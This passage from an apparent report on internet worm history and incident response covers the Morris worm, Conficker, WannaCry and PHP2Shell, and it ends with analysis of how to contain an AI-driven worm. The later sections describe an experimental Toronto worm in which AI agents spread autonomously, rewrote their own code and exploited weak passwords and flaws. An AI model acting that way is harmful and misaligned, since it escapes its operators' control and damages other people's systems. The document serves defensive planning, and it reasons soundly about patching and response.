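At least three groups solved the same problem independently, and the first explanation to reach the mailing list came more than eleven hours after Wang's. Meanwhile, sites that had fixed the mail program thought they were safe, but Purdue discovered at 2:50 pm that these machines were being reinfected. Spafford complains that Berkeley and MIT had known this for over twelve hours without announcing it, although according to the MIT account, MIT's team learned it only at about 6 pm.

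Sudduth's message could have saved most of this work. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm and was later convicted, had phoned Sudduth that night, so the three precautions came more or less from him. They covered both the mail flaw and the finger flaw, sixteen hours before Becker's description. Eichin and Rochlis say the message took about 26 hours to reach MIT, but the time stamps they print show just over 50 hours, from early Thursday to early Saturday, so they seem to have missed a change of date and a time zone. Either way, it arrived after the fixes. Faster delivery might not have helped as much as it seems, because an anonymous note whose author hopes that "it is a hoax" is easy to ignore.

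Disconnecting made sense for each site because it kept out new infections. At the MIT Statistics Center, machines that had been cleaned kept catching the worm again from their neighbours. But the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in *Computer Security* (1989) that disconnection worked in the short run but also delayed news of the fixes. Berkeley and MIT, which did much of the analysis, never cut their outside links. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

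The MIT and Berkeley groups had trouble trusting each other. Each was translating the worm back into readable code, and at 2:20 am on Friday they agreed to swap their work, but the Berkeley programmers would not pause to do it. When MIT called again at 5:45 am, the person who answered suspected a trick by the attacker. The callers gave him a number he could check in a public directory, but he never called back. The groups swapped their work only after MIT had finished its own version.

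Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the worm's release. Participants at a meeting the following Tuesday credited this almost entirely to the "old-boy" network of Unix experts who already knew one another. Many administrators outside that network, Spafford notes, first heard of the worm from a newspaper or television.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Most accounts say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet. The number comes from a television interview at MIT on the Thursday evening, in which two MIT officials said that the Internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet to get 6,000, and some wrote "at least 6,000".

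GAO objected that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cited a Harvard researcher who had polled users over the Internet and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford's figure of under 5% would mean fewer than 3,000. An early message from Stanford is some evidence for a higher total. It reported the worm on most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were about 2,500. If that was right, Stanford alone had more infected machines than the bottom of the Harvard range. The true total was probably in the low thousands, and nobody will get a much more precise figure. Cost estimates are even less precise, ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

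According to GAO, there was no official count of infections because no organisation was responsible for making one. A response team that doesn't know whether there are 1,000 infections or 6,000 cannot tell whether its fixes are working.

### What a CERT does, and what it cannot do

The Tuesday meeting was at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers, the military, the FBI and the CIA came, but software vendors did not. The attendees wanted a permanent crisis centre. The surviving record, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, includes a proposal for a quick response team with a shared set of analysis tools. It also notes that the law was an obstacle because it made one agency responsible for unclassified systems and the NSA responsible for classified ones, and the proposals involved both.

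DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had created the Internet's forerunner, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GAO dates the founding to mid-November 1988. Spafford places it after a second break-in on 29 November, when officials again cut the links between the military and research networks and called the cut a "test", which set off two days of rumour. GAO had discussed the matter with DARPA, so its date is probably more accurate.

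The first CERT had five staff and a list of over 100 specialists who had agreed to take calls. Its job was to coordinate emergency responses, collect and share information about flaws and fixes, and promote security between emergencies. Had it existed during the events in the table above, Wang, Purdue, MIT and Rochester could all have called one number on Thursday, and one trusted source could have told everyone that the mail fix was not enough.

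GAO says that CERT "has no authority", and CERT's own officials knew that people would follow its recommendations only if they respected it. A CERT can tell a vendor that a flaw is urgent, but it cannot make the vendor write a fix or make a university install it. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly supplied no fix for the two flaws. GAO wanted another body, drawn from the federal agencies that paid for the networks, to set security policy for the whole Internet.

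CERTs' lack of legal powers is also part of why the model spread. A company is more willing to report an embarrassing break-in to a team that cannot punish it, and such a team can work with people in other countries without raising questions of jurisdiction.

More CERTs soon followed the first, beginning with the Department of Energy's, which it started setting up in February 1989. Spafford had warned that separate teams might make coordination harder and even become rivals. The WANK worm tested this in October 1989. It spread through a NASA network of VMS machines, which ran different software from the Unix computers that Morris had hit. Its banner read "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", and it appeared while NASA was preparing to launch a plutonium-powered space probe. The network crossed borders, and the teams responding to the worm served different communities, in different time zones and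 under different rules.

In 1990 the teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, to work together. It now has several hundred member teams worldwide. Existing members vouch for new ones, and members can look up whom to call at another team. FIRST also maintains a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share information, but it does not run responses itself. The night-time call from MIT to Berkeley would go better today because each side could check who the other was.

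These bodies did not end the problem. In May 2000, after ILOVEYOU, Brock told a Senate subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the government needed better ways to issue warnings and coordinate (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2000). GAO had reached a similar conclusion eleven years earlier.

### Conficker, the hardest test

Defenders against Conficker, the Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, had to do more than warn people. They had to get more than a hundred organisations to act every day for months without a mistake.

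To receive orders from the worm's author, each infected machine fed the date into a formula that produced 250 random-looking domain names, the same 250 on every machine that day. The author could run the formula too, register one of the names and put new code there, which the machines would find as they worked through the list. If they had all called one fixed address, defenders would have shut it down. The machines accepted only code that carried the author's digital signature, so a rival could not hijack them by registering a name first.

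The formula was also the worm's weak point, because researchers extracted it and could then calculate the list of domain names for any future day. Registries, the companies that manage domain endings such as .com and .info, could reserve all 250 names before the worm's author did. They pointed the names at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders, and this also let researchers count the machines that connected.

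At first one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. A similar effort against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, had collapsed after about two weeks for lack of money. In late January 2009 the company asked ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates domain names, for help. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and on 3 February registries, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met in Atlanta and agreed on a joint effort that became the Conficker Working Group. When the group went public on 12 February, it had secured every name for the following ten days.

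The worm's author responded by releasing Conficker C, which was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across about 110 top-level domains, most of them country codes.

Blocking was already fragile under the old scheme, which required defenders to block 250 names a day, or 14,750 over February and March. If defenders missed one name in every 10,000, their chance of getting through those two months without a miss would have been 0.9999^14,750, or about 23%. A single miss was serious because every infected machine tried every name on the list. At 50,000 names a day, the same error rate would mean an average of five misses a day, making a perfect record virtually impossible.

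However, each machine running Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 domain names, so if the defenders missed one name, the worm's author could reach only about 1% of the machines that day, or about 5% if they missed five. The longer list therefore made each missed name less harmful. It still helped the author, because the machines could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching a few percent of them would have been enough to start spreading an update.

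The number of organisations was a worse problem than the number of names. Software can block 50,000 names as easily as 250 once somebody has agreed to run it, but the group had less than three weeks to get that agreement from registries in over 100 countries. SecurityWeek pointed out that country registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN, and local law sometimes got in the way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, adds that some registries would not act without a court order. The list of names changed every day, so waiting even one day for a judge could be too long. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The group had expected trouble from China, whose registry has close ties to the government, but the Chinese agreed as soon as a public holiday was over. Sharing the resulting data between China and the United States proved harder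 than getting the names blocked.

### What the working group achieved

The fullest assessment is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "Lessons Learned" report that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for. The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members of the working group and judged that its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was leaving the machines infected.

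On 1 April, when the world's press expected a catastrophe, the defenders blocked every domain name and nothing happened. The known mistakes came in March, when human error left two names unregistered (three, according to another passage in the report) and more machines upgraded to Conficker C. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. The defenders blocked well over 99.9% of the names during those two months but still lost part of the botnet.

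It is much less certain that they prevented a disaster. On 7 April the worm's author sent out another version through the direct links between machines, which the blocking did not affect. This version installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, and later removed itself. The author could presumably have done worse. The Rendon Group concedes that the author does not seem to have tried very hard, and lists several possible reasons, including fright at the attention. The interviewees were also judging their own work, and members reviewed the draft. The report is good evidence that rivals can cooperate to close off a channel, but weak evidence of what the author would otherwise have done.

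Members of the group described the cleanup in words like "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with the first versions of the worm. Some members thought the group should have started the cleanup earlier, and at least one thought it was never possible. Cleaning computers was harder than blocking domain names because it required the agreement of millions of owners rather than a hundred registries, and many of those owners ran pirated copies of Windows that they seldom updated.

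The official emergency teams played a surprisingly small part. The US government's response team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, six weeks after the list began. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is a little unfair, since public money had paid for some of the most useful analysis of the worm, but members generally felt that they gave the government information and got none back.

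The work against Conficker fell to volunteers with other jobs, who were exhausted by summer. They disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once. One said they would have found a way, and another said "No chance". A third thought it had already happened, and that the Zeus botnet had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker. Volunteers suggested paying for a staff of two or three next time. ICANN has since created a fast procedure for registries to get contract waivers in an emergency, but Piscitello still concludes that blocking domain names at the registries does not scale.

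### What carries over to an AI-driven worm

A known place to report, verified contacts and a way to talk when email is down would help against any worm. They may help more against an AI-driven worm than they did against Slammer, because a worm that takes days to spread leaves time for meetings. This depends on somebody recognising early that scattered break-ins are one outbreak, which would be harder than in 1988 because each break-in might use a different flaw. A CERT is better placed to see the connection than a single victim because it compares reports from many.

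The warnings would have to change. In 1988 a complete bulletin could explain how to fix two programs and tighten passwords, and in 2008 it could name one Windows update. For a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built in Toronto, a bulletin could describe what the copies have in common, since it could not list every weakness. Shared signs might include the ready-made tools the copies use to install themselves, or small machines repeatedly sending requests to a machine with a powerful chip. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, these descriptions would go out of date, and a CERT would have to reissue them more often than it does now.

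Response teams would also have to analyze an AI-driven worm differently. In 1988, the MIT team translated the worm's program into readable code and watched it run on a few isolated machines. They learned nearly everything from reading the code. An AI-driven worm's code would reveal its tools and its instructions to the model, but not what the model would do with them on a new machine. Analysts would therefore rely mainly on watching copies run in a test network, which takes many runs and expensive chips. A response team without the chips would have to borrow them, most likely from an AI company.

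Conficker's lesson about chokepoints only partly applies to an AI-driven worm. Blocking domain names worked against Conficker because every copy used the same formula to generate them and needed one to contact its operators. An AI-driven worm that makes its own decisions has less need for that contact, so there may be no list of names to block. It does need a language model and hardware to run it on, but the people who control those were mostly not involved in past responses. The Conficker group's thirty listed members were mainly registries, antivirus firms, network companies and researchers. A group with the same makeup today would be missing three kinds of company.

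AI developers are the first to contact if the worm uses a commercial model, because the developer can close the account and read the log of the worm's requests. With an open-weight model, the developer has no account to close but still knows the model better than anyone and could help predict what it will do. If the worm spreads through prompts, only the company that runs the AI assistant can filter the assistant's input.

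Companies that host models for download could stop a worm whose copies fetch the model from a public site, and could say who has been downloading it, but they could do little if the copies send the model files directly from one victim to the next.

Cloud providers may matter most, because they own so many of the chips that large models need. In the Toronto design, copies of the worm on ordinary machines depend on the few machines that have such chips, so in a real outbreak a handful of cloud companies might be able to disable many more copies than they host. This advantage would shrink as models that fit on cheap devices improve.

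If these companies tried to arrange cooperation in advance, they would have the same arguments about trust that the working group had. Its members worried about rivals gaining an advantage, competition law and leaks, and their mailing list grew to some 300 people before they split it up. One member argued that the group eventually has to share information with strangers because "you can't control who gets infected". AI developers also compete fiercely, and the records they would have to share contain their customers' conversations.

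### The new teams and channels

In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the first CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). It takes reports about flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, analyses them, and works with the makers on a fix. Through it, a hospital with an unusual computer infection and an AI developer with a suspicious account could find out that they have the same problem. Like the first CERT, it can ask for help but cannot order a developer to hand over the records of a model's activity or a cloud company to switch off a machine. Without those records, it could not tell a worm that a person launched from an agent that began spreading by itself. A team built around security flaws is also an awkward fit for uninstructed spread, where the software may have worked as designed and the fault lies in the model's behaviour.

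Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Either government can use such a channel to warn the other quickly that a worm is loose and explain that it is not an attack. This could be valuable because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese and many of the machines a worm would target are American. But the channel does not reach the engineers who would have to act unless each government has already arranged that at home. Conficker is a mildly hopeful precedent, because China promptly blocked the worm's domain names when asked, without any standing agreement. The quarrels were over data, so an incident channel that carries specific requests may do better than one that depends on each side opening its records.

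The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, brings in some of the missing companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised among other things to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the Call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert under the Call could inform other developers about one developer's discovery, as well as Microsoft, which makes Windows and runs one of the largest clouds. Unlike a legal duty to report, the promise carries no penalty, and alerts may not reach Google, which has a leading model and a large cloud.

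How much the missing deadline matters depends on how fast the worm spreads. Sudduth's warning took about 50 hours to reach MIT. An alert that late would have arrived long after Code Red had peaked, but a worm that doubles every two days would have doubled only about once in that time. If a company spent three weeks consulting its lawyers before sending the alert, the same worm would double about ten times and be on about a thousand times as many machines.

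## Patching and disclosure: closing the hole before the worm arrives

An alert is most useful when it tells people what to install. A patch protects every machine that has it, whether a criminal launched the worm or an AI agent began spreading by itself. But someone has to find the flaw and tell the software's maker, the maker has to write a fix, and each owner has to install it, all before an attacker arrives. Most of the worms in this history hit machines whose owners had not yet installed an available fix.

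Researchers and software companies argued for years about how a finder should disclose a flaw. In the 1990s many researchers published everything they found, because companies often ignored private reports. Scott Culp of Microsoft objected in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, that published attack code had given worm authors their tools. Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, a compromise that combines a private report with a deadline for publication. The first CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014. A flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare.

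Publishing a fix protects the people who install it but creates a danger for everyone else. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack machines that haven't been patched.

### Fixes that owners had not installed

| Worm | Fix available | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (fast version) | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
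| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 |

The best early measurement of patching comes from the Code Red worm. For *Code-Red* (2002), David Moore, Colleen Shannon and Jeffery Brown probed a random sample of the 359,000 infected addresses every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001. Despite widespread news warnings that the worm would restart on 1 August, only 32% of the machines had the patch by then. The share rose to 64% after the worm had started spreading again. Many owners evidently did not patch until they saw an attack under way.

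That 32% is well below Staniford and colleagues' estimate of more than half, which they inferred from the worm's slower growth. The survey is the better guide to patching because it checked for the patch directly, whereas the worm may also have slowed because some owners switched their servers off.

Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch but didn't, partly because many did not know they were running the vulnerable database. Other programs had installed a small version of it in the background. The patch was also awkward to apply, and even some of Microsoft's own machines were infected. David Litchfield, who found the flaw, had shown attack code at a conference in the summer of 2002, and the worm's author apparently borrowed from it. This supports Culp's complaint, though six months is a long time to leave a published flaw unpatched.

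Blaster appeared less than four weeks after the patch, and working attack code was public within about ten days of it. The victims were mostly ordinary PC owners with no administrator to look after their machines. The worm was also programmed to flood one of the web addresses for Windows updates on 16 August. Microsoft avoided the flood by abandoning that address, which it could do because the real update service ran elsewhere.

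### What Microsoft changed

Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff the Trustworthy Computing memo on 15 January 2002, six months after Code Red. If a new feature conflicted with security, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers attended training and searched their code for flaws. The results were mixed. Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to ship after the review, still contained the flaw that Blaster used.

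In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Until then, Microsoft had released them as often as weekly, and administrators who had to test each one before installing it fell behind. A fixed date let them plan, but a finished fix might wait several weeks for release, and attackers also knew when to expect new patches to study. Microsoft could still release urgent fixes early, as it did for the flaw that Conficker later used.

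The third change relied least on the user. A major update to Windows XP in August 2004 turned on the built-in firewall by default and pressed owners to accept automatic updates. XP had included a firewall since its release in 2001, but owners had to find the setting and turn it on. The firewall blocks most unexpected incoming connections, so a worm like Blaster cannot reach the flaw even on an unpatched PC. Worms that broke into home PCs directly became rarer after 2004. The firewall probably explains much of the decline, although home routers were also hiding more PCs from the internet, and criminals were turning to less noticeable ways of making money.

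### Witty left one day

Witty showed how little time a diligent owner might have to patch. On 18 March 2004, the security company ISS and the researchers who had found a flaw in its products announced the flaw, with a fixed version available. Witty began spreading the next evening, and it overwrote its victims' disks. Shannon and Moore found that it infected about 12,000 machines and reached most of the vulnerable ones within 45 minutes.

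Witty infected computers through a flaw in the security software their owners had installed to protect them. Few organisations can test and install a new version in a day, which is all the time they had between the flaw's disclosure and the worm. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on end users to keep up with patches had failed. One case does not prove that, since worms released so soon after disclosure stayed rare. But Witty's author presumably had to understand the flaw and write the attack by hand, and an attacker with a good language model may be able to work as fast without an expert's skills.

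### WannaCry and the hospitals

The flaw behind WannaCry was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found it and built an attack called EternalBlue to exploit it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used the attack for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released its fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and WannaCry appeared 28 days later.

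The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the victims' machines ran Windows 7, which had a free patch. News reports at the time often blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft had reserved its XP fix for customers who paid for extended support, but gave it to all XP users once the outbreak had started.

*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Fewer than half of the disrupted trusts had infected machines. The others lost systems they shared or shut things down as a precaution. The auditors counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and operations and estimated the true number at over 19,000. Hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients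 elsewhere. The disruption could have lasted longer if a researcher had not triggered a kill switch in the worm's code on the first day.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they did. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Some scanners and other medical equipment were hard to patch because only the supplier could update their copies of Windows. Most of the infected machines, though, were ordinary computers running a supported version of Windows, which trusts could have patched themselves. The auditors judged that basic security practice would have prevented the damage.

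NotPetya used the same flaw six weeks later. It could also collect passwords from a machine's memory and use them to log in elsewhere, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones around it. Its first victims caught it from an update to Ukrainian tax software, because the attackers had taken over the supplier's update system. Following the standard advice to install updates promptly therefore exposed users of that software to the worm.

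### Flaws that governments keep

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. The US government already had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep secret, and it published the rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments then weighs the flaw's value for spying or investigations against how many people depend on the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the members cannot agree, they vote. The board reconsiders each secret flaw every year. Flaws covered by secrecy agreements with suppliers or foreign partners can be exempt from the process, which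 is a serious gap because governments buy many of their attack tools.

If others rarely find the same flaw, keeping it secret does the public little harm until someone steals it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 15% to 20% for several widely used programs. The NSA reportedly held EternalBlue for about five years. Over five years, a constant annual rate of 5.7% gives a 25% chance of rediscovery, and a rate of 15% gives a 56% chance.

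Both estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching. AI probably raises the rate, because many organisations can now run similar models over the same code. In August 2026, two teams reported the same serious flaw in PHP on the same day, though the coincidence is less striking because both were working in the same bug-hunting programme. Still, a government that expects a flaw to stay secret for seven years should probably expect less time today.

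### PHP2Shell, the current test

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, which became public in October 2026, let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Code Red spread through the same kind of flaw in Microsoft's web server, so PHP2Shell is a fair test of how well patching works now, even though it was not a worm.

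The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw whose first signs a developer noticed in 2024. Nobody could show a practical attack, and every proposed fix risked breaking something, such as the many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure". Nothing forced a decision, because no outside finder had set a deadline.

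On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, auditing PHP in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the cloud security firm Wiz reported another way in later that month. The repair took ten weeks. Volker Dusch of the Foundation explained part of the reason to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The PHP project publishes source code, but most servers run versions packaged by distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, or software images built on top of those. All of these suppliers needed the fix in advance, as did the largest hosting companies and firms such as Cloudflare, which filter web traffic and could block attacks on sites whose owners were slow to patch.

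Sharing a secret that widely makes a leak likely. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such case. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, without technical details. The Foundation announced that critical fixes were coming and moved the release forward to 21 October. It waited until then because distributors were still preparing their packages. Around 20:00 UTC, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next day, the distributor Chainguard released patched software more than six hours early, and attackers could have studied it to find the flaws.

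Owners thus had about a day's warning of a flaw they could not yet fix. Some, including French public bodies, the University of Vienna and Nintendo, took their sites down, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Others used the time to find out where they were running PHP. But the notice also helped attackers prepare. Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify told Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, that attackers were listing every server that ran PHP, sorted by version, so they could strike once they had compared the old code with the new.

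At least one attacker had started earlier. One of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, logged an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release (Poireault, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, 2026). Nobody has explained how the attacker knew. The attacker may have learned of the flaw through a leak from one of the many organisations with advance access, or found it independently. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the following day.

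### How much damage followed

Very few of those attempts worked. A day after the release, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful break-in. Thomas Caspers of Germany's cyber agency, quoted by Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, had expected attackers to move much faster. Much of the circulating attack code ran only on specially prepared test machines. Real servers scatter a program's data to random places in memory, so an attacker has to discover or guess where it is. By 23 October the security company VulnCheck had found a way around that protection but had seen no other public attack that did the same, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*.

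The best public evidence that attacks succeeded comes from honeypots run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers got three of them to run 35 commands on 24 October. Karimi pointed out that the set-up favoured the attacker, so the result proves that an attack can work but not how often. The Israeli security company Dream claimed that a separate attack had taken control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. If Dream's claim is right, the flaws did real harm to selected victims. Two large security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, each reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig,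 2026).

On Monday 26 October the US cyber agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited and ordered federal civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday. The first CERT, in 1988, could only make recommendations. CISA's order does not bind companies or state governments, however, and it came five days after the fix. CISA counts attempts as exploitation, so the listing did not mean it knew of any victims.

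The attacks were still growing at that point. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cites a Delft laboratory that had logged over 50,000 attack requests from more than 600 addresses, with the busiest hour on the morning of 26 October. Trail of Bits, a security firm, said it had a private attack that worked on normally configured servers. By the end of the month, though, a feared wave of website hacks had largely not happened, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

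Whittaker credits both the early distribution of patches and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. The two are difficult to separate, but luck seems to have mattered more in the first days, because tens of millions of servers were still exposed and attackers were already trying. If the flaws had been as easy to exploit as Code Red's, there would have been a great many victims even with a day's warning and a head start for the big hosts.

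In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the journalist Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. Closing a website for a day was a reasonable precaution for a bank, since a video of a working attack was circulating and there was no patch. Nobody outside the small group with the details could tell that the attack would be hard to reproduce. But shutting down is expensive, and owners who remember October as a false alarm may keep their sites up next time.

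Patching went faster than in 2001. The scanning company Censys counted about 1 million services with a fixed version on 22 October and more than 10 million by 27 October, out of some 42 million. That is nearly a quarter in six days, compared with a third of Code Red's victims in almost two weeks, though the two counts cover different kinds of machine. The pace probably could not last, since Jardim estimates that about half of PHP websites run versions too old to receive an official fix. Some distributors supplied patches for older versions, but a site that nobody has updated for years is unlikely to get one.

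Owners who had already patched had to patch again. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Another related flaw became public two days after the October release, and until PHP fixed it in November, owners had to change a setting to protect themselves, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

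### More flaws than people can repair

PHP2Shell was one of many software flaws being found. AI is rapidly speeding up their discovery in both old and new software, as Whittaker notes, and the pace has surprised and alarmed many people who work in security.

Repairs can still take a long time. PHP2Shell took ten weeks to fix, even though it was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation and several people worked on it full time.

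The shortage is mostly of people who understand the code. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, repeated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Volunteers and small foundations maintain much of the software that large companies rely on, and they cannot hire enough people to keep up with the reports they receive.

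This strains coordinated disclosure. A 90-day deadline makes sense when a maintainer has three reports to handle. If there are three hundred, publishing on schedule would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws, while waiting would leave those flaws for anyone with a similar model to find. Finders could help by sending a tested fix with each report and by starting with the flaws that an outsider can reach over a network, which are also the most useful to a worm.

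### Can anyone patch away an AI-driven worm?

Guan and colleagues argue that patching one weakness closes only one path, because the worm adapts its attack to each target, uses weak passwords and bad settings as well as software flaws, and can read new security advisories and act on them within days.

Weak passwords and unsafe settings are the hardest problems to address through patching. Guan and colleagues published a map of one run that shows the weakness behind each takeover. Roughly half were flaws in particular products, including one in the Drupal website software from 2018 and one in Windows printing from 2021, and owners could have installed fixes for those years ago. Others were reused passwords, a key left in a program's code, and an industrial device that required no login. A vendor's update can't fix a reused password. Worms have exploited passwords since 1988, when the Morris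 worm guessed them, and NotPetya also used passwords to get into fully patched machines.

Five days after the fix for PHP2Shell came out, nobody had publicly shown a reliable attack on ordinary servers, although much of the security industry and many attackers were trying. Greig had written on the day of the fix that most attackers could use AI to build a working exploit in under an hour. One startup did build one in less than a day, but an attack that works once is much less useful to a worm than one that works on thousands of differently configured servers. Owners can therefore have days or longer to patch after an advisory if the flaw is hard to exploit. Simple flaws leave less time, and the Toronto worm's success with recent flaws mostly involved public exploit instructions.

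Even if all the premises hold, each fix still takes targets away. The following example shows how much that can matter. *All its numbers are invented.*

A company has 10,000 machines on one network, and an AI-driven worm could get into 4,000 of them. Of these, 2,000 have only software flaws that a patch would fix, 1,200 have only weak passwords or bad settings, and 800 have both. Each copy of the worm tries two randomly chosen machines a day and runs for ten days before somebody wipes it. An attempt on a machine with a weakness succeeds half the time.

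In ten days a copy makes 20 attempts. On average eight of them are against machines with a weakness, and four of those succeed. Epidemiologists call this number R, the new infections that each infection causes. It equals K, the initial growth rate in the equation for earlier worms, multiplied by the time that a copy survives. Here,

R = 20 × (machines with a weakness / 10,000) × 0.5.

An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A worm that starts on one machine has about R^5 copies in its fifth generation, as long as it still has plenty of uninfected targets.

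| What the company does first | Machines the worm can enter | R | Copies in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Patches three-quarters of the machines with software flaws | 2,500 | 2.5 | 98 |
| Patches all of them | 2,000 | 2 | 32 |
| Patches all of them and corrects passwords and settings on 1,200 | 800 | 0.8 | Fewer than 1 |

Complete patching halves the number of targets for the AI-driven worm. The reduction applies again in every generation, so the fifth generation is 32 times smaller. This slows the worm but does not stop it. An older worm that could use only the software flaws would have started with 2,800 targets. Patching three-quarters of those would have left 700 and an R of 0.7, so that outbreak would have died out.

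Slowing the worm gives the other responses more time. If the company patches everything and finds and wipes each copy after four days instead of ten, R falls from 2 to 0.8, and the outbreak ends even if no one changes a password.

Suppose that the company in the example has fixed every old weakness, but newly published flaws expose 100 machines a day, and each machine stays exposed for 20 days until someone patches it. At any moment 2,000 machines are exposed, which again gives an R of 2. Patching within five days would cut that to 500 machines and an R of 0.5. If AI then doubled the rate at which new flaws expose machines, R would rise to 1, and the company would have to patch even faster to be safe. The surge in discoveries and the shortage of repairs could therefore help even a worm that never finds a new flaw itself.

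The example might be more favorable to defenders than a real network. A capable worm would not pick targets at random, could retry a machine after a failure, and could make more attempts per day as models get faster. The Toronto worm, however, spread at a roughly steady pace rather than exponentially. Under those conditions, removing half the targets would reduce the spread by a factor closer to 2 than to 32. Each fix helps in both cases, but how much it helps depends on how the worm spreads.

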